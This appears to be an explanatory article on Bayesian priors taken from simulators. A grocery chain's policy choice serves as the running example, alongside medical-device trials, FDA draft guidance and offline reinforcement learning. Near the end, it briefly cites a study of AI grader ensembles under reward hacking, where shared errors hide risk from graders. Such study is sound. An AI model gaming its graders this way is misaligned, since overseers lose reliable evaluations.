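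The researchers tested whether the score could separate ten good priors from ten bad ones after 5, 10 and 15 rounds. It separated them better than an earlier method, DynaBO, on all five benchmark tasks, and reliably on four. The exception was a wind-farm simulation with a smooth landscape, which their probability model represents too coarsely. They also forced the program to accept bad priors. The paper says in one place that the search recovered on all six tasks in this test, but elsewhere it excludes two of them.

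This test of detection was fairly easy because the researchers centred the bad priors on the worst of 10,000 randomly chosen settings. The grocery chain's prior, by contrast, favours a reasonable policy and only overstates its profit. Seng and colleagues also stress that the score is not a formal test. Its threshold therefore does not guarantee any particular rate of false alarms.

Another weakness of using the score to judge priors is that a suggestion can score badly either because the evidence contradicts it or because nobody has tried anything like it. Seng and colleagues also use a low score as a sign that the program has little information about a setting. The filter could therefore reject an expert's suggestion because it is new, even though trying something new may be the expert's most valuable advice.

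### Missed errors and false alarms

Passing the check is only weak evidence when there are few trials. After ten store-weeks of A, the chain would miss the $1,000 error about two times out of three. Raising the threshold would catch more errors but also produce more false alarms.

Repeated checks produce false alarms too. The 5 percent error rate applies to a single check at a time fixed in advance. If the chain ran the check after each of the first 100 store-weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about one in three. Testing more policies also raises the chance. With 20 independent policies and a correct prior for each, checking each policy once would produce at least one false alarm 64 percent of the time.

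A chain that wants to check the results every week can instead track the ratio of the data's probability density under a wider prior to their density under the stated one. If the stated prior is right, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent, no matter how often the chain checks. If the wider prior has a standard deviation of $1,000, A's results would, with average luck, bring the ratio to 3.3 after 25 store-weeks and to 20 after 59. This is slower than a single check but far quicker than waiting 150 store-weeks for the estimates to cross.

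No check can test a prediction about an action that nobody has tried. Suppose the simulator is right about A, but B would earn $5,600, not the predicted $4,400. If the chain runs only A, every check passes, even though the chain earns $600 less per store per week than it would with B. A failed check on A can raise doubts about B's prediction if both predictions come from the same equations, but it does not show whether B's prediction is too high or too low.

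A conflict may also leave the decision unchanged. If A had averaged $6,000 instead of $4,000, the p-value would still be 2.5 percent, but the chain would choose A with or without the prior. In Theimer's example, the check also rejects the optimistic prior when 76 of 80 trials succeed. But a tester with no prior knowledge would be about 90 percent sure that this system meets the requirement, so the bad prior does little harm.

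### What to do after an alarm

Evans and Moshonov suggest comparing the conclusions with those from a prior that contains almost no information. If the difference is too small to matter in practice, the planner can ignore the conflict. For the chain, the difference is large. Under the stated prior, A has a 93 percent probability of being better than B. If the chain drops the prior for A and keeps the one for B, B has an 81 percent probability of being better. The choice of policy therefore depends on a prior that the chain now has reason to doubt.

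The chain should then look for a cause, starting with recording errors and shared shocks such as the storm. If those do not explain the gap, it can check whether managers placed large orders in busy weeks, which would suggest that the simulator overstates other large orders too. It can also collect more data, which Evans and Moshonov consider scientifically justifiable, although a prior worth 100 store-weeks loses influence slowly. Trying B for a few weeks may be more useful, since the chain has no real data on it.

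More data do not help in the same way if the simulator's equations are wrong. Kelly, Warne and colleagues explain in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) that the posterior then generally settles on the parameter value that brings the simulator statistically closest to reality. That value may not be meaningful, as in the earlier friction example.

The obvious repair is to widen the prior, and for Dirichlet priors *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* recommends doing so by lowering the concentration. But Evans and Moshonov think that simply modifying a prior to avoid a conflict is hard to justify scientifically, although they consider it possible to replace the prior with an uninformative one.

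The result depends on how far the chain widens the prior, which is one reason for caution. If the chain stops as soon as the check passes, at a standard deviation of about $317, its estimate for A is $4,615 and it keeps A. If it instead chooses the width that makes the observed data most probable, about $917, the estimate is $4,160 and it switches to B. Both rules sound reasonable, and an analyst who has already seen the data can pick the one that gives the preferred answer.

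A wide enough prior always passes the check, so passing it after widening the prior would prove nothing. More generally, Theimer advises against building and testing a model on the same data, because this makes analysts overconfident in the results.

Widening the prior after an alarm also does the most damage when the alarm is false. If A really earns $5,000 and averaged $4,000 only by bad luck, the chain would discard a correct prior just when its data were most misleading. The chain can reduce these problems by setting the width from the record of past forecasts, or by choosing the width with one batch of trials and updating the estimate with a new batch. It could also adopt, before the first trial, a prior that automatically loses weight when the data disagree with it.

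## Priors that give way when the data disagree

There are four main ways to build a prior that allows for the simulator's errors from the start.

The examples below return to policy A, which earns $4,000 instead of the predicted $5,000. If the chain uses the stated standard deviation of $200 and has average luck, it takes 150 store-weeks to switch to B, which earns $4,400.

### Adding the simulator's past errors

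The simplest construction adds a variance for the discrepancy:

prior variance = stated variance + discrepancy variance

The chain can estimate the second term from its record of past forecasts:

discrepancy variance = average squared gap − sampling variance − stated variance

Suppose the squared gaps between prediction and reality for ten earlier policies average 1,010,000, and each real average has a standard error of $100. Subtracting the sampling variance (100²) and the simulator's stated variance (200²) leaves 960,000, so the discrepancy has a standard deviation of about $980. Adding the simulator's variance back gives the prior for A a standard deviation of $1,000. The prior's weight then falls from 100 store-weeks to 4, and the chain switches after 6.

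Ten errors give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Its 95 percent interval runs from about $700 to $1,750, which corresponds to prior weights from 8 down to 1.3. If most of the errors have the same sign, the chain should also move the centre of the prior.

### Power priors

Medical statisticians often discount earlier data with a power prior, which raises the likelihood of those data to a power a between 0 and 1:

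prior ∝ (likelihood of the earlier data)^a × initial prior

*Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* applies this to a 100-patient pilot trial of a medical device. If 10 patients had a serious adverse event and a is 0.3, the pilot counts as 30 patients with 3 events.

For the chain's normal prior, the power multiplies the prior weight:

posterior mean = (a × n₀ × prior mean + n × trial average) / (a × n₀ + n)

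With a = 0.25, the simulator counts for 25 store-weeks and the chain switches after 38. Using a fixed power a has the same effect as dividing the stated variance by a, so it is another way of widening the prior. The discount stays the same whether real results match the prediction or contradict it.

### A mixture of two priors

A robust mixture does respond to the results. It combines an informative prior, in case the simulator is reliable, with a vague one in case it isn't:

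prior = 0.8 × normal(5,000, SD 200) + 0.2 × normal(5,000, SD 2,000)

The chain updates each component in the usual way. It also updates the odds between them, according to how well each one predicted the trial average:

new odds = old odds × density under the informative prior / density under the vague prior

The odds of the informative component against the vague one start at 4 to 1. If A averages $4,000 over 25 store-weeks, this result is 0.42 times as probable under the informative component as under the vague one, and the odds fall to 1.7 to 1. After 50 store-weeks with the same average, they are 0.4 to 1.

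| | Before any trial | After 25 store-weeks | After 50 store-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the informative component | 80% | 63% | 29% |
| Estimate from the informative component | $5,000 | $4,800 | $4,670 |
| Estimate from the vague component | $5,000 | $4,040 | $4,020 |
| Combined estimate | $5,000 | $4,520 | $4,210 |

The combined estimate falls below B's $4,400 after 33 store-weeks. By then the chain has lost about $13,000, compared with $60,000 under the stated prior.

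### Heavy tails

A normal prior gives almost no probability to values many standard deviations from its centre. Student's t distribution has the same general shape but heavier tails:

density ∝ (1 + (value − prediction)² / (ν × scale²))^(−(ν + 1)/2)

The tails become heavier as ν, the number of degrees of freedom, gets smaller. A t distribution arises when a planner is unsure of the variance. If the chain averages over the variances that are plausible given its ten past errors, it gets approximately a t distribution with ten degrees of freedom.

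With ν = 3 and a scale of $200, the estimate for A is $4,620 after 25 store-weeks, and the chain switches after about 46. The heavy tails matter more when the data conflict extremely with the prior. If A averaged only $2,000 over 25 store-weeks, its estimate would still be $4,400 under the stated normal prior, level with B, but about $2,230 under the t prior.

The next table compares the speed of correction with the costs when the simulator is right.

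| Prior for A | Store-weeks before the switch, if A earns $4,000 | Chance of wrongly preferring B after 25 store-weeks, if A earns $5,000 | Standard deviation after 25 store-weeks averaging $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, SD $200 | 150 | under 0.1% | $179 |
| Widened to SD $1,000 | 6 | 4% | $371 |
| Power prior, a = 0.25 | 38 | 0.1% | $283 |
| Mixture | 33 | 0.3% | $196 |
| Student's t, ν = 3 | 46 | 0.1% | $206 |

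Widening the prior corrects the error fastest but discards most of the information in an accurate simulator. The widened prior's standard deviation of $371 carries as much information as 29 real store-weeks, while a standard deviation of $179 carries as much as 125. The mixture and the power prior correct the error at about the same speed as each other. But when the real results agree with the simulator, the mixture keeps most of the simulator's precision, because agreement raises the weight of the informative component.

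### Simulated patients in device trials

In *Incorporation of stochastic engineering models as prior information*, Haddad, Himes and Thompson (2017) used a power prior with simulated patients to study fractures in cardiac leads, the wires that connect an implanted device to the heart. Their simulator combined the bending stress on leads, taken from images of real patients, with a formula for how many bends a lead survives.

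The scheme from the first section gives simulated patients more weight the better they agree with real ones. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* explains that the comparison deliberately favors a simulator that predicts too many fractures over one that predicts too few, because predicting too few could make a dangerous device look safe.

Two trials of renal denervation, a procedure that treats high blood pressure by disabling nerves near the kidneys, used the same approach to borrow from pilot studies. *Rationale and design of two randomized sham-controlled trials of catheter-based renal denervation* describes the calculation. The researchers compare the old and new data and obtain a number p, which is near 0 if the data seem to come from different populations and near 1 if they seem to come from similar ones. A Weibull function turns p into the power:

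a = 1 − exp(−(p/λ)³)

The researchers simulated how each design would perform, then set λ to 0.25 in one trial and 0.50 in the other. If p were 0.25, the first trial would give the pilot data 63 percent of their full weight and the second only 12 percent.

Suppose the grocery chain used this function with λ = 0.25 and took p from its conflict check. It would switch from A to B after 12 store-weeks. If A really earned $5,000, the chance of wrongly preferring B after 25 store-weeks would be about 3 percent, ten times as high as with the mixture.

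#### Error rates

Haddad and colleagues tried several discount functions and found that the type I error rate (the chance of declaring success when there is no real benefit) and the power (the chance of detecting a real benefit) varied even with the same number of real patients. They concluded that engineering models can make a trial shorter and smaller while keeping the error rate and power under control.

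To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the grocery chain knows that B earns $4,400 and will adopt A if the probability that A earns more than B exceeds 95 percent after 100 store-weeks.

| Weight given to the simulator | Chance of adopting A if it earns only $4,400 | Chance of adopting A if it earns $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 91% |
| 25 store-weeks | 14% | 97% |
| 100 store-weeks | 75% | over 99% |

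If the chain required a higher probability before adopting A, so that the first error rate was back at 5 percent, the power would also return to 91 percent. With a fixed prior, the chain's rule amounts to a minimum trial average, and restoring the error rate restores the old minimum. *Bayesian methods: a potential path forward for sepsis trials* makes the same point about a planned analysis that borrows from an earlier trial. A favourable prior cannot increase power while the error rate is held strictly at its usual limit, so anyone who wants the extra power must accept more false successes when the prior is wrong. According to the same paper, the FDA's guidance for device trials allows looser control of this error if the prior is credible.

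#### A tuberculosis vaccine

*Bayesian Augmented Clinical Trials in TB Therapeutic Vaccination* (Kiagias, Russo and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to a simulator of the immune system. The trial had 75 vaccinated and 75 unvaccinated patients, and the discount function suggested adding about 25 simulated patients to each group.

The simulated patients hardly changed the results. In the control group, the median odds of recovery went from 0.538 to 0.544, and the interquartile range of the estimate went from 0.182 to 0.184. Twenty-five equally informative real patients would have narrowed that range by about 13 percent. A likely reason is that the simulated patients informed only the effects of characteristics such as age, not each group's underlying recovery rate.

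The example is also weak evidence about real trials, because the "real" patients were synthetic and the researchers chose the discount function's settings after seeing how it behaved on these data.

### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) is a nonbinding draft that does not cover devices. Most of its examples borrow from earlier trials, but in two the company used a model to predict patients' responses. The developers of the diabetes drugs empagliflozin and linagliptin built models from earlier studies to predict how children would respond.

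The draft explains why borrowed data often need a discount. If a trial in children used the adult results at full weight, those results alone could meet the usual criteria for success, whatever the children's results were. The FDA therefore often considers it more reasonable to centre the prior near the adult benefit but make it wider.

The FDA distinguishes static discounts, such as raising the old data's likelihood to a fixed power, from dynamic ones, which depend on how similar the old and new data are. Dynamic discounts protect better against conflict between the prior and the new data, but companies must choose and justify more settings, such as the measure of similarity and how quickly borrowing declines as the data diverge. For mixture priors, the FDA interprets each weight as the probability that a data source applies to the new trial, and considers choosing the weights the main difficulty.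 It does not prescribe a method or a standard discount.

Before running a trial, companies should simulate it under a wide range of conflicts between the prior and the data, including one in which the drug has no effect. They should fix the prior in the protocol, show how the conclusions change under other reasonable priors, and reassess the conflict once the results are in.

The FDA recommends against using the type I error rate to measure how much a prior borrows from earlier data. Borrowing assumes that those data are relevant, so the agency considers it inconsistent to judge the prior by what happens if there is no effect. This argument is weaker for a simulator with no record of success, because the planner doubts its relevance.

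### Fading priors in automated search

DynaBO, which an earlier section mentioned as a rival to a newer method, uses time to weaken a prior. Fehring, Wever and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization*, designed it to search for good settings for machine-learning models. Users can suggest promising regions at any point. For a single suggestion, the program ranks settings by:

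usual score × (prior density)^(β/t)

In the exponent β/t, t is the number of trials since the user supplied the prior, and β is a tenth of the planned number of trials. Suppose a user's prior is half as high at the best setting as at a poor one. After 1 percent of the planned trials, the exponent is 10, and the prior multiplies the best setting's score relative to the poor one's by about 0.001. This factor rises to 0.5 after 10 percent of the trials and 0.93 by the end. A bad prior therefore does the most harm at the start, but the influence of a good prior fades just as quickly.

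The program also has a safeguard that does use the results. It compares settings drawn from the prior with settings near the best one found so far, and rejects the prior if the prior's settings look much less promising.

Fehring and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the search eventually finds the best setting with probability one, even with misleading priors, so in the limit its best result matches that of an ordinary search. This guarantee holds without the safeguard, but it does not limit the loss after a given number of trials.

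In the experiments, deceptive priors made the search worse. The safeguard helped considerably on every task except training a language model, where it often failed to detect the bad priors. In a longer test of 500 trials, the program recovered without the safeguard when it modelled the results with Gaussian processes, but needed the safeguard when it used random forests, another common type of model. On two tasks the safeguard wrongly rejected helpful priors, and DynaBO trailed an older method until the user supplied a second prior.

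In *HAPBO*, Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato (2026) limit the prior's influence from the start. Their program multiplies each setting's score by a number between 0.1 and 1, so a bad prior can never rule out a setting that otherwise looks promising. For searches without measurement noise, they prove that the loss shrinks at the standard rate, up to a factor of at most 10. This is more informative than a guarantee about what happens as the number of trials goes to infinity, but a tenfold increase in loss would probably be too much for a planner with only 25 trials.

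### Who chooses the settings?

All these constructions replace one doubtful number, the stated variance, with others that somebody has to choose. The chain's mixture is fairly sensitive to them:

| Weight of the vague component | Its standard deviation | Store-weeks before the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2,000 | 55 |
| 20% | $2,000 | 33 |
| 50% | $2,000 | 17 |
| 20% | $20,000 | 64 |

In the last row, a vaguer component makes the chain slower to abandon the simulator, which may be surprising. A component with a standard deviation of $20,000 spreads its probability over absurd profits and gives little to any particular result, including $4,000, so the informative component looks better by comparison. The vague component should therefore be only wide enough to cover errors that could really happen.

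Even so, every row is much better than 150 store-weeks. The planner can benefit without finding the perfect weight, but must choose the weight before seeing the results. The FDA suggests a formal process for collecting experts' judgements can sometimes help. In a comment on the draft, the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2026) asked for more guidance on handling disagreement among experts. It also asked for minimum expectations for simulating conflict and drift, and for checking the calibration of dynamic discounts.

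### New policies and missing data

Past errors describe past policies, even though they may seem more objective than expert judgement. If the chain's ten earlier policies all involved moderate orders, their errors may be a poor guide to the error for a policy with much larger orders. In the earlier friction example, effort 10 was outside the measured range, and the fitted line's error there was about twenty times its error at effort 2.

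*Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (Woody, Ghaffari and Hund, 2019) proposes a method for predicting outside the range of past data. The method adjusts how much weight the fitting data receive so that the parameters' intervals contain the true values as often as they should. But it works only if its assumption about the form of the discrepancy between simulator and reality holds, and the planner cannot fully test that assumption outside the range of past data.

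The four constructions, like the conflict check, cannot correct a prediction for a policy that nobody tries. If the chain runs only A, its estimate for B stays at $4,400 however wide or heavy-tailed the prior is.

A mixture can help indirectly if the chain believes that the same fault would affect both predictions, because it can then use one shared weight for A and B. In the case where A disappoints, 50 store-weeks of A would reduce the informative component's weight from 80 to 29 percent for both policies. The standard deviation for B would rise from about $910 to $1,690, but the estimate for B would not change.

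Greater uncertainty about B matters only if the chain's rule for choosing policies takes it into account, as Thompson sampling does. If the mixture were the prior for both policies, Thompson sampling would initially choose B in about 15 percent of weeks, compared with about 1.7 percent under the stated priors.

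## Choosing policies that tolerate a wrong model

The grocery chain can also keep its beliefs and change how it chooses between policies. So far it has mostly used the policy with the highest expected profit. Under a robust rule, it would favour a policy that would still do acceptably well if the simulator were wrong.

### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. Under risk, the planner knows the probabilities but not the outcome, as when the chain knows that A's weekly profits average $5,000 with a standard deviation of $2,000. Under ambiguity, the planner has several models and does not know how much weight to give each. Under misspecification, the models give wrong probabilities in ways the planner does not know.

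Max-min, a classic rule for ambiguity that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, scores each policy by the model under which that policy does worst. In the two demand models from the discussion of Thompson sampling, model 1 predicts a profit of $5,000 for A and $4,400 for B, while model 2 predicts $4,200 for A and $4,800 for B. If the models are equally likely, both policies have an expected profit of $4,600. Under max-min, A scores $4,200 and B scores $4,400, so the chain picks B. B was the better policy in both cases where Thompson sampling failed, but it would be the wrong choice if A really earned $4,700 and B $4,300.

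Max-min assumes that one of the listed models is right. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, drop this assumption. In the most common version of their rule, the value of a policy is:

minimum over all distributions p of [expected profit under p + λ × distance from p to the nearest listed model]

The minimum includes distributions that nobody has proposed as a model, but the added term makes a distribution matter less the further it lies from every listed model. A small λ represents a strong fear of misspecification. As λ grows, the listed models increasingly determine the minimum, and the rule approaches max-min. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues therefore interpret a max-min planner as someone who worries about which listed model is right but not about whether all of them are wrong.

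The usual distance is relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the planner has one model, which predicts a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, lowering the mean by d costs λ × d²/(2s²). The minimum is at d = s²/λ, and the value of the policy becomes:

m − s²/(2λ)

The rule therefore subtracts a penalty from the predicted profit, and the size of the penalty depends on the simulator's stated variance.

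### Why the choice of distance matters

Instead of charging for distance, a planner can set a limit on it and consider every distribution within a radius r of the prediction. Statisticians call this set a ball. In a relative-entropy ball, the worst case for a normal prediction keeps the same spread and has a lower mean. Setting d²/(2s²) equal to r gives the largest possible reduction:

d = s × √(2r)

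With the stated standard deviation of $200, a radius of 2 protects the chain against an error of $400. The chain would need a radius of 12.5 to cover the real error of $1,000.

A Wasserstein ball is defined by how far probability has to move. Shifting a whole prediction down by $1,000 moves it a distance of $1,000, whether the prediction is wide or narrow. No distribution within that distance has a mean more than $1,000 lower than the prediction's.

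| Stated standard deviation | Error covered by an entropy ball, r = 2 | Error covered by an entropy ball, r = 12.5 | Error covered by a Wasserstein ball, radius $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $100 | $250 | $1,000 |
| $200 | $400 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |

An entropy ball of fixed radius protects the chain least when the simulator reports the least uncertainty. This is a serious weakness if the stated spread is small only because it leaves out the discrepancy.

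An entropy ball also excludes any distribution that gives positive probability to outcomes with zero probability under the model. In the earlier example with 100 saved draws, the lowest was about $4,500. No entropy ball around those draws, however large, would include a distribution that gives the real value of $4,000 positive probability, but a Wasserstein ball could. The main theorem of Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues rules out distances that allow such distributions, but they note that dropping one of their axioms would admit these distances.

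Neither ball corrects the choice between A and B if both policies get the same allowance. Subtracting $1,000 from each prediction leaves A at $4,000 and B at $3,400, so A still leads by $600. The chain would switch to B only if it allowed for a larger error in A's prediction than in B's. For example, allowances of $1,000 for A and $200 for B would leave A at $4,000 and B at $4,200. The chain might have good reason to do this, perhaps because A's orders are larger than most past orders. But it would need evidence other than the stated variances, which are equal.

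The result also depends on which prediction the chain puts the ball around. Weekly profits have a standard deviation of $2,000, so an entropy radius of only 0.125 around the weekly prediction would cover a $1,000 error. But a ball around the weekly prediction also penalises a policy for variable profits, even if the simulator predicts their average perfectly.

### Letting the data set the level of concern

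A fixed λ makes the planner equally cautious whether the model has predicted well or badly. In the rule that Lanzani, in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, proposes, caution depends on the model's record. Lanzani measures concern by the equivalent of 1/λ and sets it with this formula:

concern = log-likelihood ratio / (c × number of trials)

The log-likelihood ratio compares how well the best listed model and the best model in a much wider set explain the data. The constant c controls how strongly the planner reacts to this ratio. If a listed model explains the data well, the planner worries less that the listed models are wrong and returns to maximising expected profit.

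Lanzani proves that, with a suitable c, this rule has two properties. First, the planner's long-run average payoff is at least close to the payoff guaranteed by the action with the best worst outcome. Second, if one of the models is nearly right, the planner loses little more than a planner with a correct model might lose by never trying a better action. Because the second property still allows that loss, the rule does not prevent lock-in, in which an untried action keeps the value the simulator gave it.

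The rule can also make a planner alternate between policies. Suppose the chain never revises the simulator's predictions, which are right for B but $1,000 too high for A. Weekly profits have a standard deviation of $2,000 under A and $1,200 under B. The robust values are then:

- A: 5,000 − concern × 2,000²/2
- B: 4,400 − concern × 1,200²/2

The chain starts with A. Each week of A adds 0.125 to the log-likelihood ratio on average, so concern rises, and once it passes about 0.00047 the chain prefers B. B's results fit the simulator, so the ratio's weekly average falls, concern falls with it, and the chain goes back to A. With c = $100, the chain ends up using A in about 38 percent of weeks. Lanzani shows that a central bank with a faulty model of inflation could alternate between cautious and aggressive policies in the same way.

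In this example the chain loses an average of $150 per store per week, compared with $400 if it always used A. But if it updated its estimate of A's average, it would eventually switch to B for good. The rule is more useful for errors that updating within the listed models cannot remove. The rule also works here only because A's profits vary more than B's. With equal variances, rising concern would lower both values by the same amount and never change the choice.

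Concern that the model is wrong can even make a mistake worse. In one of Lanzani's examples, a buyer does not realise that sellers with higher asking prices tend to have better goods, and so bids too little. The results do not fit the buyer's model, so the buyer becomes more cautious and finds a bid of zero more attractive, because its result is certain.

### Robust Markov decision processes

Many policies involve a sequence of decisions. A Markov decision process describes such a problem with a set of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. In a robust Markov decision process, the planner specifies a set of plausible models and chooses the policy with the best worst case. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, write the objective as:

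maximum over policies of [minimum over models in the set of the policy's value]

In the earlier shelf example, the simulator gave an empty, half-full and full shelf probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose the profit from then on is $5,000 if the shelf is empty, $4,600 if it is half full and $3,600 if it is full of ageing stock. The expected value is $4,780. If the chain allows an error of up to 0.1 in the probability of any set of outcomes, the worst case moves 0.1 of probability from an empty shelf to a full one. The value falls to:

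0.6 × 5,000 + 0.2 × 4,600 + 0.2 × 3,600 = $4,640

The planner works backwards from the last week, using this worst-case value instead of the expected value at every step. If the gap between the best and worst states stayed the same, the $140 reductions would add up to about $7,000 over a year. The usual method also lets the worst case differ between states and actions, so it can combine errors that could never occur together. This makes it more pessimistic than the planner may intend.

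The planner still has to decide how large the set should be. Parikh and colleagues point out that methods for transferring policies from simulators to real systems assume a known limit on the simulator's error. They describe robust dynamic programming as protection against a fixed description of what the planner doesn't know. If that description leaves out confounding or later drift, reality may be worse than the worst case in the set.

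### Penalties for uncertain predictions

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy from recorded data without running new trials. It may first learn a simulator from the data and then train the policy inside it. MOPO, a method from 2020, discourages the policy from exploiting errors in the learned simulator by subtracting a penalty from each predicted reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form:

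penalised reward = predicted reward − w × u

Here u measures the simulator's uncertainty and w is a weight. MOPO-style methods usually train an ensemble, a group of models fitted to the same data, and base u on how much their predictions differ. MOReL, a related method from the same year, builds a pessimistic simulator that penalizes the policy for leaving familiar situations.

A penalty can guarantee good results if it is at least as large as the simulator's real error. For a single decision, the argument has three steps:

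1. The chosen policy's real value is at least its penalised value.
2. Its penalised value is at least that of the truly best policy, because the planner chose the highest penalised value.
3. The best policy's penalised value is at least its real value minus twice its penalty.

The planner therefore loses at most twice the best policy's penalty. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar limit for sequences of decisions, with the penalties summed along the best policy's path. If the chain applied penalties of $1,000 to A and $100 to B, it would choose B, and the guarantee would limit its loss to $200. If both penalties were $1,000, the chain would still choose A, and the limit would be $2,000.

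#### Does the penalty repeat the original mistake?

The guarantee holds only if the penalty is at least as large as the real error, but u usually comes from the same models that made the prediction. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested such an estimate on a learned simulator of a four-legged robot, using an ensemble of five predictors. After 100 simulated steps, the length of run that the method uses to train policies, only 4.6 percent of errors were within one stated standard deviation, compared with 68 percent for a well-calibrated normal prediction. If the errors were normal, they would be about 17 times as large as the stated spread implied.

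Yet predictions with more disagreement generally had larger errors, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The disagreement was just too small. The five predictors share most of one neural network, and the software feeds all of them the average prediction at each step, so their differences cannot build up as the error does. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose to 33 percent.

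A larger weight w can correct a spread that is too small by a constant factor, but not one that is too small by a factor that grows as the simulation runs. Singh therefore used real data to rescale the spread separately for forecasts of different lengths. This restored the 68 percent coverage but did not fix the more extreme errors. The study used one robot and one dataset and did not train a policy, so it does not show how much the faulty penalty would harm a policy's performance in practice.

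Disagreement may also be less reliable in unfamiliar situations. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested learned world models and found that disagreement was a useful guide to error near the training data but a worse one further away. It remained informative, though, in two further tests on new kinds of cases.

Errors that all the models share are harder to handle. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses this problem for groups of AI models that grade answers. When the models share an error, they can disagree little even though the risk is high, and detecting the error requires an outside reference or further assumptions in addition to the scores. The same reasoning applies to the chain's demand draws, which all share the simulator's error about A.

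These penalties can still work well in practice. *MOBODY* (2025) combines data from two systems that behave differently and uses disagreement among seven models as a penalty. This simple measure was enough for good performance in its experiments. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that ensemble uncertainty usually correlates strongly with error in unfamiliar situations, but that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often make policies worse.

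So penalising policies by the model's own uncertainty can repeat the mistake of trusting its stated variance, especially when setting the size of the penalty. Suppose the simulator's stated standard deviations were $300 for A and $100 for B, both five times too small. With w = 1, the penalised values are $4,700 and $4,300, and the chain chooses A. With w = 5, they are $3,500 and $3,900, and it chooses B. The simulator's output correctly showed that A's prediction was riskier, but the chain needed real data to find the right weight. If the models disagree equally about both policies, no weight will change the choice.

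### Objections to robust rules

One objection to robust rules is that they can be too cautious. Hansen and Sargent warn that a planner who considers only bad outcomes may choose extreme policies that do poorly in normal conditions. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that has data on only one of two options, and that option succeeds half the time. An ensemble's predictions disagree about ten times as much for the other option, so a large enough penalty on disagreement makes the learner choose the familiar one every time, even if the other is much better. A Bayesian learner without a penalty briefly tries the unfamiliar option. If that option is worse, the learner returns to the familiar one after a small loss, and if it is better, the learner keeps it and gains a lot.

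Ni and colleagues built a method on the same principle and tested it on 33 datasets. It performed about as well as leading cautious methods and set new records on seven datasets. On the more realistic tasks, it did best where the recorded behaviour was poor, or where it was of medium quality and the data covered a moderate range of situations. The method is still somewhat cautious, because it stops a simulated run when the models disagree too much. Its advantage in the two-option example depends on experimenting after deployment, which may be unacceptable if one bad trial could do serious harm.

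Planners can also vary how cautious they are. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that penalties need careful tuning and may restrict exploration. Its method prepares several policies with different levels of caution, then chooses among them to suit the situation once real interaction begins.

Critics can also object that the radius is arbitrary, since a large enough radius can justify almost any refusal to act. Hansen and Sargent acknowledge that the axioms behind such rules do not determine the form of the penalty. Lanzani describes earlier work that addresses the objection by setting the radius according to how often a statistical test would confuse the model with its worst-case alternative. If the chain accepts a 10 percent error rate for such a test and has 25 store-weeks of A, it would have to consider averages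 up to about $1,025 below the prediction. With 100 store-weeks, the figure would be about $513. The allowance then depends on how much real data the chain has rather than on the simulator's stated spread.

The chain can also calculate how large an error in the simulator would change its choice. B is better if the simulator overstates A's profit by at least $600 more than it overstates B's. If the two errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of $1,000, the chance of this is about one in three. A manager may find it easier to judge whether such a difference in errors is plausible than to choose a radius r.

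Hansen and Sargent also recommend inspecting the worst case itself. In the example with two demand models, if the starting weights are equal and changes to them carry an entropy penalty, each model's worst-case weight is proportional to exp(−profit/ξ), where ξ plays the same role as λ. With ξ = $400, the worst case for A gives model 2 a weight of 88 percent. With the penalty included, A's value is about $4,430 and B's is about $4,550. If the chain has strong evidence against model 2, it can see that the rule is relying on an implausible case.

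Planning for the worst case also tends to favour the status quo. Suppose the chain's current policy reliably earns $4,200 a week. Subtracting an allowance of $1,000 from A's predicted $5,000 leaves $4,000, so the chain keeps the current policy. But if errors in predictions like A's average zero and have a standard deviation of $1,000, A has a 79 percent chance of being better and an expected gain of $800 a week. Caution is the better choice here because A really earns $4,000, but over many such decisions it would usually lose money, unless the optimizer's curse had inflated the predictions.

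Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues build this preference into their rule. Their caution axiom requires the planner to choose a sure outcome over an uncertain one unless the uncertain one is better under every listed model, after allowing for that model's possible errors. They also develop versions without this axiom, in which the planner averages over the models instead of using the worst one. These versions still allow for misspecification in each model, but a single pessimistic model can no longer determine the choice.

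The status quo can have a bad worst case too. A policy with a long record may fail if a competitor opens nearby or shoppers change their habits, and a fair comparison would allow for that. Hansen and Sargent criticise the idea that uncertainty should always lead to inaction, because waiting to learn more can do more harm than acting now. The chain could avoid both a full rollout and an indefinite wait by running a limited trial of A. A robust rule based only on the immediate worst case would exclude even that trial, because it doesn't count the value of what the chain would learn.
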